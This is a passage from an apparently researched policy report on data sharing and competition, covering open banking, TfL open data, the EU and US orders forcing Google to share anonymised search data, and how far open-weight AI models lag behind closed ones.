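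Data were only part of what made these contracts valuable. Firms with contracts in areas with few cameras also increased their commercial output, by about 5.8 products over the three years. On these estimates, data-rich firms would have achieved about three-quarters of their increase with a data-poor contract.

The study has two main weaknesses. Beraja and colleagues did not see what data the police gave each firm, so they inferred the amount from the number of cameras in the area. They also counted registered products rather than sales, and sorted them by type of customer using a machine-learning model that was right about 72% of the time in tests. Such errors would usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one, but they make the estimated size of the effect less reliable.

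Only selected firms got access to this data, so it was not open. The researchers identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and only about 1,100 of them won any government contract. Those whose first police contract was data-rich were, on average, about six years older than firms that never won a contract, and had about seven times as much capital. Government data may therefore have widened the lead of established firms, although the study did not measure market shares. Firms also submitted lower bids for the data-rich contracts, which suggests they were willing to give up some revenue to get the data.

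The case supports the argument that data are nonrival, since the same video helped make products for both the police and shops. It offers no evidence that a small firm could have used the video equally well. It also leaves out the harm to the people in the video, who could hardly refuse to take part.

### London's transport data

Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the city's buses and Underground, began releasing its timetables and live service information in the late 2000s. By 2017 it offered more than 80 data feeds, free for commercial use, and over 12,000 developers had registered. The data are mostly about vehicles, stations and roads, so they raise few of the privacy problems that come with search or bank records.

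Deloitte's *Assessing the value of TfL’s open data and digital partnerships* (2017), commissioned by TfL, estimates the benefits at £90 million to £130 million a year, compared with a cost of about £1 million a year to publish the data.

| Benefit | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Time saved by passengers | £69–89 million |
| Additional bus journeys | £0–20.5 million |
| Contribution of app companies and their suppliers to the economy | £12–15 million |
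| Text-message charges avoided, and the value of new alerts | £5.4 million |
| Publicity campaigns TfL did not need | £0.75–1.5 million |

Most of the total comes from time savings, which depend on how many passengers use apps and how much the apps change their behaviour. Deloitte had no comparison group, such as a similar city that kept its data closed. Many people could have planned much the same journeys without the open feeds, because TfL's own website offers similar information and 83% of Londoners used it. For text messages, Deloitte assumed that everyone who now gets this information from an app would otherwise have paid 12p for a text.

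The true benefit could be much smaller than Deloitte's figure, but even a tenth of that figure would be about ten times the cost of publishing the data. *Improving Journeys by Opening Data*, an academic case study by Stone and Aravopoulou, adds little independent evidence on this point because it relies mainly on TfL's own data and on interviews with its staff.

The data led to new products. More than 600 apps used them by 2017, up from the 362 listed in an earlier case study, *The Global Impact of Open Data*. They also helped some new or small firms, including the journey planner Citymapper. Deloitte estimates that the data supported about 500 jobs at app companies that would not otherwise have existed, but does not explain how it determined that these people would not have built something else without the data.

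The evidence is less clear on which firms gained the most users. Google, Apple and Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, all used the data alongside the smaller firms. Only 19 of the 600 apps had passed a million downloads. Deloitte reports that 42% of Londoners used an app with TfL data, but doesn't break this down by app. Large map platforms may well have gained the most users, since Google and Apple put their maps on phones that people already own, but these figures are not enough to confirm it.

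Large platforms also had data to offer in return. TfL's partners give it data that it doesn't collect itself, such as traffic reports from drivers. A new bus app has few users and little data to trade. *The Global Impact of Open Data* raised a related concern that an app such as Google Now could combine public timetables with Google's private location records and become hard for users to leave.

TfL lost nothing by sharing its data, because it earns money when people travel and a good app from another company helps it. A private firm that competes with the recipients of its data has the opposite incentive, so London's success gives little guidance on how such a firm would behave under a legal duty to share.

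### Investment after open banking

A bank can see when its customers get paid, what they spend and whether they miss payments. Another lender usually cannot, so it risks attracting mainly the borrowers that the bank has good reason to avoid. This problem, which economists call adverse selection, discourages new lenders from entering, even if they could serve many customers more cheaply.

Open banking, a form of data portability, lets customers tell their bank to share these records with another company. It suits lending well because a lender deciding on one application mostly needs that applicant's history.

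In 2017, the UK competition authority ordered banks to give authorised companies free access to customers' account data by 2018. Financial start-ups (fintechs) had sometimes got similar data by logging in with a customer's password and copying it from the screen, but this was less secure and often failed. Studies of open banking therefore measure the effect of improving access rather than introducing it.

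The most detailed evidence is from *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2025), which examined the rules in 168 countries and found that 49 had adopted open banking by October 2021. For 21 countries with an established venture capital market, the study then compared investment in fintechs before and after adoption, using countries in the same region that had not yet adopted open banking as controls.

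After adoption, the number of fintech deals rose by about 36%, and the amount invested more than doubled. For the median country, this meant about seven more deals and $125 million more investment a year. There was no sign of a difference before adoption. Investment in cryptocurrency and other digital assets, which rely little on bank records, did not rise. This suggests that the increase did not come from general enthusiasm for financial technology, which would probably have raised both.

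Babina and colleagues attribute the increase in deals to the policies that forced banks to share data. This is what one would expect if banks were hoarding data to protect their profits. The increase was also somewhat larger in countries where more people said they were comfortable with fintechs having their data, though the evidence for this is tentative.

The number of separate comparisons is smaller than it looks, because EU countries adopted a common law and the study counts them as one. The sample also leaves out countries with little venture capital, where start-ups may find it much harder to use new data. A deal shows that investors expect a firm to win customers, not that it has done so. Some of the money will also have gone to start-ups that already existed, so the evidence that opened data brought in new firms is good but indirect.

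### Loans to smaller businesses

Babina and colleagues also studied a related British business lending scheme that required the nine largest banks to share a firm's account, loan and company credit card records with other lenders if the firm agreed. The scheme covered only firms with annual sales below £25 million, so they could compare firms below the limit with slightly larger ones, before and after data sharing began in 2017.

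In an average year, 5.3% of the firms borrowed from a lender they had not used in the previous three years. The scheme raised that share by about 1.5 percentage points for eligible firms, an increase of 29%. The effect came entirely from customers of the nine banks that had to share data, which makes it much more likely that data sharing caused it.

Most of the new loans came from non-bank lenders. The increase in loans from other banks was too small to distinguish from chance. Firms that found a new non-bank lender also paid less interest afterwards, which suggests they got better terms.

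Firms with no earlier loans saw no measurable benefit. Babina and colleagues think this is because the shared records mostly helped new lenders identify good borrowers, and banks had already lent to many of them. The data thus increased competition to lend to firms that could already borrow, but did not help other firms get loans.

All the firms had sales between £10 million and £40 million, so the study provides little evidence about a shop or a self-employed plumber. It covers only secured loans, though these make up most lending to smaller firms in the UK. More importantly, a firm that finds a new lender may also keep its old bank. The result is strong evidence that outsiders won business, but not that the large banks' overall share fell.

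### Who can lose when customers share?

Sharing data is voluntary, but it can still affect people who refuse. Suppose half of all borrowers have a 2% chance of default and half have a 10% chance. A lender that cannot tell them apart expects 6% of them to default. If 60% of the safer borrowers share their records and none of the riskier ones do, the lender expects a default rate of about 7.7% among those who refuse. A safe borrower who refuses for privacy reasons therefore looks riskier than before and may have to pay more to borrow.

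This effect is weaker when borrowers care strongly about privacy. If every safe borrower shared their data, the lender would expect a 10% default rate among those who refused. When many safe borrowers refuse for privacy reasons, the lender can infer less from a refusal.

Babina and colleagues modelled borrowers' choice of whether to share their data, using estimates from the US mortgage market. About 60% of the borrowers who are cheapest to serve share their data, and almost none of those with medium or high costs do. Riskier borrowers face less favourable pricing, but more lenders enter and compete for everyone. In the main version of the model, the added competition outweighs the worse pricing, and all groups end up better off.

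He, Huang and Zhou are less optimistic. In Babina and colleagues' summary of their work, sharing can improve lending decisions but has an ambiguous effect on consumers' welfare and banks' profits. In Babina and colleagues' own model, the entry of new lenders compensates people who would otherwise lose from sharing, so a country where sharing attracted few new lenders might get the higher prices without the competition to offset them.

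The risk is smaller when companies use the data for financial advice. A budgeting app that knows more about someone can give more useful suggestions, and its maker has no reason to charge riskier people more. In a 2020 survey of UK consumers, 8.6% used open banking for advice and 5.5% used it for credit. Those who used it for advice reported somewhat better financial knowledge, and those who used it for credit were more likely to have a credit card or personal loan. Neither finding shows cause and effect. For example, people who want a loan have more reason to sign up for a service that helps them get one.

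### More users, but fewer customers for big banks?

Use of open banking in the UK has grown quickly. Open Banking Limited, which oversees the system, found in its *Open Banking Impact Report* that one in five consumers and businesses used open banking in March 2025, up from one in 17 four years earlier. It put the number of active users that month at 13.3 million.

Open Banking Limited's latest figures are higher but measure something different. Its *New analysis reveals £43bn annual open banking opportunity for the UK economy* (2026) reports more than 17.51 million connections, 145 authorised providers and 36.04 million payments in January 2026. There are fewer people than connections because Open Banking Limited counts someone who uses several brands more than once, as it cannot identify them (Open Banking Limited, 2025). It still refers to 17 million people in its publicity.

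Small businesses use open banking to send transactions straight to their accounting software. Open Banking Limited estimates that this saves them £1.4 billion a year in time and administrative costs. It has an interest in a high figure, but the benefit is easy to understand, and businesses don't have to change banks to get it.

Growing use of open banking is poor evidence that the largest banks are losing market share, because people need a bank account to have any records to share, and most open banking services work alongside that account. Babina and colleagues' model predicts that existing banks will lose some business and profit to outsiders. Their loan data show outsiders gaining, but do not cover the banks' total share of lending or deposits.

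Open banking might even help a large bank keep its customers. Customers who disliked the bank's budgeting tools once had to put up with them or switch banks, but can now add a better app without moving their account.

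## Has forcing Google to share its search data worked?

It hasn't worked so far. Google has had to offer search data to rivals in the European Union since March 2024, but by July 2026 the data had only one customer. The European Commission then ordered Google to offer much better data from January 2027, and Google has asked a court to suspend the order. In the United States, a judge ordered Google to share data in September 2025, and both sides have appealed.

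### Google's first offer

Google opened a programme to license its search data on March 6, 2024, the day before Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act began requiring it to share that data. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026), a trade-press account of the Commission's decision, explains how Google filtered the data.

Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed that exact text in the previous 13 months. It released the clicks, views and average rank of a result only if at least five signed-in users had seen that result in the same country, on the same type of device and in the same quarter. If too few had, Google merged the figures for all devices, and then for all countries.

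These rules removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries but only 30% to 40% of searches, because the popular queries remained in the data. The Commission published ranges to protect Google's business secrets. Rivals needed the popular queries least, since even Cliqz, the small German search engine, did well on those.

Google released the data once a quarter, so they were 4.5 months old on average when a customer received them. They also came only as totals, so a rival could see how many people in Spain had clicked on a result, but not whether they had come straight back and tried another.

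A full data set for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the customer's revenue. Google's price per query implies that the set contained about 1.1 billion queries, so rivals were turning down a very large amount of data. The only customer had bought a small sample.

The offer had so many faults that its failure is weak evidence against data sharing in general, and it's hard to tell which fault put customers off. Some rivals may also have been waiting for better terms, since the Commission was pressing Google to improve its offer and speaking to more than 20 other organisations in the process.

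### What Google must share now

The European Commission's decision of July 16, 2026 specifies how Google must comply with the law. It does not find that Google has broken the law, and it imposes no fine. Google must anonymise and then share the same data it collects to improve its own search engine, according to the Commission's press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

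| | Google's programme, 2024 | Commission's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for rare queries | At least 30 signed-in users typed the whole query | More than 50 signed-in users typed each part of it |
| Unique queries this test removes | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals for each result | A separate record of each search |
| Age on arrival | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
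| Location | Country | Region, if enough people searched there |
| Price | €1.6–9.9 million for a full quarter | Google's cost of sharing, plus a limited return |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |

Each record contains the query as the user typed it and any corrected version, along with the language, type of device and approximate location. It lists the results Google showed and their positions on the page. It also shows which results the user clicked, in what order, and roughly how long they spent on each. A quick return to the results suggests that the page they visited did not help.

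Google must also show where advertisements appeared and whether users clicked on them, but it removes the advertisers' web addresses. PPC Land gives an example from the decision of why rivals want this data. The search term "odm" can refer to hockey or to a type of manufacturer. Suppose 70% of people who search for it click on a hockey advertisement, 10% on an ordinary hockey result and 20% on a result about manufacturers. A rival that saw only the clicks on ordinary results would conclude that most people wanted manufacturers. Under the order, the rival will know that most people clicked on an advertisement, which makes the other clicks a poor guide, but it won't know that the advertisement was about hockey.

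Rivals will receive the data in daily batches, at least seven days after each search. That is soon enough for queries people make again and again, such as a question about an unusual illness, but it won't help with searches for today's news.

The shared data includes some of the searches that Google answers with AI. Rivals will get data from AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of some results pages) and the first query of each conversation in AI Mode (Google's chat-style search). The data does not yet include Gemini, Google's separate chatbot. The Commission considers Gemini a way of using Google Search but has left the terms for sharing its data to later talks. If people move their questions to Gemini, the shared data will cover less of what they ask.

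To limit copying, the Commission bans recipients from systematically reproducing Google's results and lets Google forbid them from looking up answers in the data and showing those answers directly to users. The Commission also expects recipients to develop their own technology because of the seven-day delay and the five-year limit. But they can still train a ranking system on Google's rankings, and an auditor may struggle to tell when that becomes copying.

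### Who can buy the data, and at what price?

The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out the conditions. An applicant must have offered a search engine in the EU for at least two years in a row, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Either way, it must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. Google can reject companies under EU sanctions and those controlled by a country that poses a serious security or data protection risk.

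These rules keep out firms with no real interest in search, but they also exclude some real entrants. A new search engine has to win 50,000 users while its results for rare queries are still poor. Read literally, the rules also exclude a company founded three years ago that launched its search engine last year, however much money it has raised. The Commission accepts that some entrants will miss out, but suggests they could benefit indirectly if a larger recipient improves the search results it sells them.

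An eligible company must then pass an independent audit before it gets the full data, another within six months and one every year after that. It has to keep the data in a separate, secured system, record who uses it and delete it after 13 months. Meeting these requirements could easily cost a small firm more than the data itself.

Google wanted to charge what the data were worth. PPC Land reports that Google's estimates of their total value reached $20 billion to $25 billion, depending on the method. The Commission instead limited the price to the extra cost of preparing and delivering the data, plus a return on the capital required that cannot exceed Google's average cost of capital. Very large recipients, such as Microsoft, may be charged an extra margin, but small and medium-sized firms never are.

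Recipients share the common costs equally, so the price depends on how many there are. If anonymising the data costs Google €12 million a year, three recipients would pay €4 million each, while twelve would pay €1 million each. An equal share is harder for a small search engine to afford than for a large one, whereas Google's old prices at least rose with the recipient's revenue.

Cost-based prices for the data also give Google almost no reward for attracting the users who generate it. In Rhodes and colleagues' model, this could weaken Google's incentive to keep attracting them. The Commission thinks the incentive will survive because Google keeps its algorithms and the shared data are less detailed than its own. This seems likely for now, since Google earns far more from advertising than it could from selling data, but the model covers effects on prices and innovation over many years.

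### Can chatbots have it?

ChatGPT and its competitors can apply for Google's search data. Google argued that a chatbot is a virtual assistant rather than a search engine, partly because people don't use one to reach a particular website. The Commission replied that chatbots do provide links when people ask for them. A chatbot with a search tool also has to find, index and rank web pages much as any other search engine does.

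The Commission includes them because it believes Google could otherwise carry its lead in search over to AI. In its view, Google's chatbots find information on the web better than their rivals do because of the click and query data from Google Search. This resembles Prüfer and Schottmüller's domino effect, in which a firm uses data from one market to enter another.

A chatbot developer may use the data to improve its search tool, including by training models that find and rank pages. It may not use the data to train a general-purpose model, the part of a chatbot that writes the answers. In practice, these two uses could be hard to separate. For example, a developer might train its search tool on Google's data and later train its general-purpose model on conversations in which people used that tool. Before releasing any model trained on the data, the developer must also check that the model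 doesn't repeat the data in a way that could identify users.

The largest recipients may be AI companies rather than search engines. OpenAI has declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT in the EU, so it would qualify easily. The order might then produce a strong competitor to Google but do little for small European search engines.

### The trouble with rare queries

The rare queries that rivals need most are also the most revealing, and Google has far more of them than anyone else. Aurélien Mähl, who works on public policy at the search engine DuckDuckGo, cited figures from the US trial on 3.7 million different phrases that people entered in Google or Bing during one week. Of these, 93% were entered only in Google and 4% only in Bing (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

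The Commission found that 80% to 90% of the different queries made worldwide over 13 months each came from a single user. A filter that requires 30 people to have typed the same words discards all of these queries, but keeping them would release text that only one person wrote.

Such a query may expose someone by including a name, an address or a phone number. It may also be harmless alone but revealing alongside that person's other searches. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search records with a number in place of each user's name. All of one woman's searches had the same number, so reporters were able to identify her by combining her queries about numb fingers, a local landscaper, her own surname and the place where she lived.

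To deal with the first risk, Google must split each query into parts and check how many people have used each part. For example, Google's old filter would have dropped "numb fingers after cycling in the rain" unless 30 people had typed exactly those words. The new filter keeps it because each word is common. A full name or an address counts as one part, so a query that contains someone's address passes the new filter only if more than 50 people have searched for that address. Google must also drop queries that are longer than about 95% of those in the same language.

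For the second risk, Google must remove usernames, IP addresses and exact times, and put the records in random order. It may link up to three queries from the same user if each one follows from the last, as when someone corrects a spelling. At least 1,000 users must also share the same language, location and type of device on a given day, though they need not have typed the same query. If a region has too few such users, Google gives only the country, and if the country has too few, it drops the record. The Commission calculates that 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

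### Google's privacy case and the Commission's reply

Google argues that data are legally anonymous only if identifying someone is practically impossible before the data leave the company. It says contracts cannot make up for a weak filter, because neither Google nor the Commission could reliably detect a recipient that broke its promises. Recipients also have their own search records, often about the same people, which they could compare with Google's. A combination of common words can also still identify one person.

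The Commission accepts that its filter leaves some risk. It relies on contracts and audits to make that risk insignificant, and draft guidelines it wrote with the EU's data protection authorities support this approach. It also interprets the duty more narrowly than Google does, as protecting the person who searches but not everyone named in a query. The footballer Kylian Mbappé's name can therefore remain in a query as long as the person who searched for him stays anonymous. General privacy law still protects people named in queries.

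Both sides have tested the filter. In April 2026 Google told journalists that its security team had needed less than two hours to link searches, including some about pregnancy, to named users. The Commission says the whole exercise took at least two months and 10 to 15 engineers, who picked out extreme cases and had unlimited computing power. The exercise did not show that an attacker could find a particular person or identify large numbers of people. Google's claim also concerned the draft rules, which required a group to have only 50 users, not 1,000.

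In one week of European data, Google found about 2,400 queries that contained both a name and an exact address, or about 125,000 a year if that week was typical. The Commission considers such queries extremely rare, and they are rare as a share of all searches. Google counted them before checking whether more than 50 people had used each part of the query, so the new filter should remove most of them.

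The Commission hired two outside experts to test whether an attacker could work out which queries came from the same person. In a group of 1,000 queries on similar topics, the attacker was right as little as 10% of the time, and with unrelated queries the results were close to guessing. That is reassuring, because the queries that identified the woman in the AOL records were mostly unrelated. Very similar queries were much easier to link. The experts' report put the success rate for these at 20% in a group of 5,000, but the Commission later corrected it to about 50%.

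Together, the tests suggest that most people whose searches Google shares would face little risk. They don't rule out harm to a few, and Google points out that the experts concentrated on English queries and on searches made on the same day. Tests by an independent team with access to the finished data set could provide much better evidence, and the Commission can change the filter if they reveal a problem.

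As an alternative, Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar query that had passed the 30-user test. In the Commission's example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow". Google's method scored the two as 97% similar, although the second might come from someone planning to drive. The Commission calculated that less than 10% of unique queries would keep their original wording over 13 months, so a rival trying to learn how people phrase unusual questions would get mostly substitutes.

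Another option was to keep the data on Google's computers and let rivals use it there. This would have been closer to Prüfer's idea of a trustee, except that the trustee would have been Google, the company with the most to lose. The Commission rejected this option because its own experts had struggled for weeks to get proper access to a system that Google ran for them.

Public opinion is hard to judge from the consultation on the draft. According to the decision, Google contacted more than 60 outside organisations and people, and at least 30 of them then responded to the consultation or wrote to the Commission, mostly agreeing with Google. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The search engines that supported the Commission also have an obvious interest, because they would benefit from cheap data.

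### Who checks Google's figures?

DuckDuckGo welcomed the new filter, but Mähl says the duty's success depends on enforcement and complains that outside auditors will examine the recipients and not Google. Google itself will report how many queries the filter removes and how much the work costs.

Small technical choices could greatly affect how much data Google shares. Google must use software to detect names and addresses, and every detected name must pass the 50-user test as a whole. If the software is too sensitive and mistakes an obscure product for a person, Google will drop queries about that product even though each word in them is common. The filter's cost is also hard for outsiders to check, since only Google knows how much computing power it needs.

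Mähl is right that the order doesn't require an outside audit, but it does include some checks on Google's figures. Google must use publicly available detection software and tell the Commission how it has set the software up. Every quarter, it must tell recipients what share of queries each step removed. The Commission can also audit Google's costs.

His worry has some basis in Google's record. In 2025 the Commission asked Google for one week of Irish search data to test the old filter. The Commission waited more than three months, found inconsistencies in the data and had to ask for a new set. It says the statistics supplied with the new set still contained errors, which Google did not address. An annual outside audit of Google would cost little compared with the audits recipients must pay for, and it would also protect Google against false accusations.

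### Google's appeal

Google challenged the order at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg at the end of September 2026 (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It objects to sharing "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The Commission disputes this description because recipients will get no user's search history beyond the short runs of up to three queries.

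Google also asked the court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). An appeal doesn't stop an EU decision from applying, so the request for suspension matters more in the short run than the appeal, which could take years. To win a suspension, Google has to show that it has a serious case and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the court rules on the appeal.

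This is probably why Google warns of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). Nobody can take back leaked data, which helps its case. But the court usually looks for harm to the company asking for the suspension, and Google's main public argument is about harm to its users. In 2024 the same court refused to suspend the Digital Markets Act's duties for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, because ByteDance had not shown that the matter was urgent.

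Google also says the order amounts to expropriation, because rivals could use its data to imitate algorithms it spent years developing. Hirst (2026), in *EU order for Google search data draws concerns technical and political*, reports that critics outside the company also likened the order to expropriation and that the US government lobbied against it.

As of early December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on the suspension, so the original timetable still applies. Google had to finish the anonymised data set in November, but neither Google nor the Commission seems to have announced whether it did. Google must settle the price and start sharing the data in January 2027. Even if it meets that deadline, few rivals are likely to have the full data in January, because they must first pass an audit and decide whether the price is worth paying.

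### The American order

Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled against Google in 2024, issued the US order in September 2025 as a remedy for what Google did. The order does not punish future conduct or create a general duty for large platforms.

Google has to share data with "qualified competitors". To qualify, a company must meet security standards, agree to audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest in search. AI companies can qualify if they compete in search. The order sets no minimum number of users, which makes it more open to new firms than the European one.

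| | EU order | US order |
|---|---|---|
| Data on users | A record of each search, in daily batches | The data behind two of Google's ranking systems |
| List of web pages | Only pages that appeared in results | A one-time copy of part of Google's index |
| Data on advertisements | Where they appeared and whether users clicked | None |
| Price | Cost of sharing plus a limited return | Marginal cost |
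| Duration | As long as Google Search is covered by the law | Six years |

The two ranking systems are Glue, which draws on a detailed log of queries, results and clicks, and RankEmbed, an AI model that has helped Google most with rare queries. Competitors get the user data that went into these systems, but not the systems themselves. The copy of the index lists the web pages Google knows about and when it last visited them, but doesn't include Google's judgment of each page's quality. Google must also sell competitors search results for up to five years, so they have something to show users while they build their own search engines.

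The government had also asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, share its advertising data and show users a choice of search engines, but he refused. He banned exclusive deals but let Google go on paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine, partly because companies that depend on this money would suffer without it. In the experiment with Bing, defaults and unfamiliarity kept many more people with Google than the quality of its data did. If the same is true on phones, Mehta's order does more to reduce Google's data advantage than to address the larger obstacles of defaults and unfamiliarity.

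Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the remedies don't match the seriousness of the offence. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in the case.

Google appealed in January 2026, and the government has appealed too. *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the government wants to keep the monopoly verdict but overturn the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states that joined the case want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Without a ban, they argue, Google could use the gains from its past anticompetitive conduct to buy future defaults (*States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Law360).

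Google wants the court to throw out the verdict. It argues that it won by offering a better product, and that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If it succeeds, it will no longer have to share data in the United States. The European order would still apply, because it doesn't depend on Google having broken any law.

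Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They still disagree about what Mehta's order requires. In October, more than a year after his decision, Google complained to the lower court that the government was demanding more than the order required (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). No competitor appears to have reported that the American data improved its search results.

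### What would success look like?

The 2024 programme suggests that a duty to share data achieves little if the company under that duty designs the filter and sets the price. The data covered by the 2026 order are far more useful on paper, but no rival has trained a search engine on them, so nobody can yet say whether the order will do better.

The first signs of whether it has worked will be how many companies apply, pass the audit and pay for a second year, and which companies they are. Rijo notes that Bing and DuckDuckGo already have the technology to use the data, while the European search engines Ecosia and Qwant would need to build it. If only large American firms take part, the others are probably held back by the cost of using the data rather than by a lack of data.

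A recipient could then measure the benefit quite easily by training one version of its ranking system with Google's data and one without, showing each to randomly chosen users, and comparing clicks and ratings for rare queries. Search engines run tests like this all the time. They may prefer to keep the results secret, but the Commission could ask for them in the review it must complete by July 2028.

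The Commission should also track how many queries each recipient answers from its own index. Most smaller search engines buy at least some of their results from Microsoft or Google, so a better ranking system doesn't make them independent. One unnamed company told the Commission that it was building an index to handle about 80% of its traffic.

Market share will be the hardest measure to interpret. Allcott and colleagues' simulations suggest Google's data would barely change Bing's share on desktop computers, so a flat share wouldn't prove the data were useless. If recipients' results for rare queries improve but they still don't gain users, the Commission should look at defaults instead. A rise in rivals' share could also mislead, because from July 2027 a separate order will give rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones as Google's own assistant. That could win them users even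 if the search data had no effect. Comparing similar search engines that start using the data at different times would give the clearest evidence, but there may be too few of them for a reliable answer by 2028.

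## Do open algorithms and open-weight models narrow the gap?

Open-weight models have narrowed the gap between what outsiders and leading firms can build with AI. By one measure, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026. Published recommendation code has helped competitors very little, and free machine-learning tools seem to have mainly helped firms that already had skilled staff. None of these gives an outsider the leader's customers or computing power.

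### X's recommendation code

In March 2023 Twitter (now X) published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' feeds. The code takes predictions of how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each by a number that reflects how much the company values that reaction, and adds up the results. At the time, a reply that the post's author then responded to counted 150 times as much as a like.

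This told users and marketers what the feed rewarded, but a competitor would have needed the trained models that make the predictions. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* notes that the company left out the model weights, key parameters and data. The published numbers also go out of date because platforms change them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out. Twitter changed its own soon after the release.

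X published new code in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) described the code as complete and reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised to update it every four weeks. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called it "redacted" and said that such releases give a false impression that outsiders can audit the system. A further release in May included a small demonstration model but not the weights X uses, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026). The public record then showed only two sets of changes, which suggests that X had missed its four-week schedule, although it may have erased earlier changes from the record.

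A rival can learn from X's code how a large platform designs its feed. But code and data are complements, so to use the code, the rival would have to train the missing models on records of its own users' behaviour. Even a perfect copy of X's feed would do little for a network that people's friends and favourite writers had not joined. No large competitor appears to have built its feed on X's code.

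### Who gained from TensorFlow?

In November 2015 Google released TensorFlow, its software for building deep-learning systems (neural networks with many layers), free for anyone to use. Such tools save firms from writing difficult mathematical routines. They also make it easier to learn to build these systems, so more people do.

Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, compared firms' stock market values before and after the launch to see which firms investors expected to benefit. Rock measured how many employees at each firm had AI skills, using more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from the professional network LinkedIn. Firms that already employed many people with AI skills gained value quickly, while firms with a lot of work that machine learning might automate did not.

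TensorFlow, though free, therefore seems to have been worth most to firms that had the staff and other assets to use it. This fits the finding by Babina and colleagues that investment in AI was linked to faster growth mainly at large firms. However, the TensorFlow study relies on share prices, which reflect what investors expect, and it covers only listed companies, so it leaves out the thousands of start-ups that TensorFlow may have helped.

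### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

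The lag depends on when one measures it. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Raschka's figures for other launches show no obvious trend. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and, in 2026, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

How far open-weight models lag depends on the field and the type of test. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at four months in early 2026, but its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions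 they have seen, even by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

A lag of a few months matters more for some jobs than for others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on tasks that take a person eight to 12 hours. A roofer who uses AI to write quotes wouldn't notice that lag, but a start-up selling an AI agent for long programming jobs might lose customers because of it.

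### What they cost to run

Any company with enough computers can host an open-weight model and sell access to it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found as many as 19 companies offering the same model, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. (A token is a piece of text, often about as long as a word.)

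The strongest open-weight models are less of a bargain. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running the same set of tests on several models available in July 2026.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
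| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3's price per token was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but testing it cost only 29% less, partly because it generated about twice as many tokens as a typical model. It was also the slowest of the five models. The cheapest model in the table was closed, so buyers do not necessarily need open weights to get a low price.

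Few small firms could run Kimi K3 on their own computers. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even if each one takes only half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Holding them would require at least 18 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes each. Smaller models need much less hardware but perform worse. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single chip is 23 points behind the leader on an index where Kimi K3 scored 57.

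Most small firms will therefore rent an open-weight model from a host. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, tested six open models and found that the quality of the same model varied sharply between hosts. One host performed almost normally on knowledge questions but terribly on multi-step reasoning. More expensive hosts were faster but not reliably better. A large company can test several hosts before choosing, whereas a small one may conclude that the model itself is bad.

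### Why did cheaper models win so little use?

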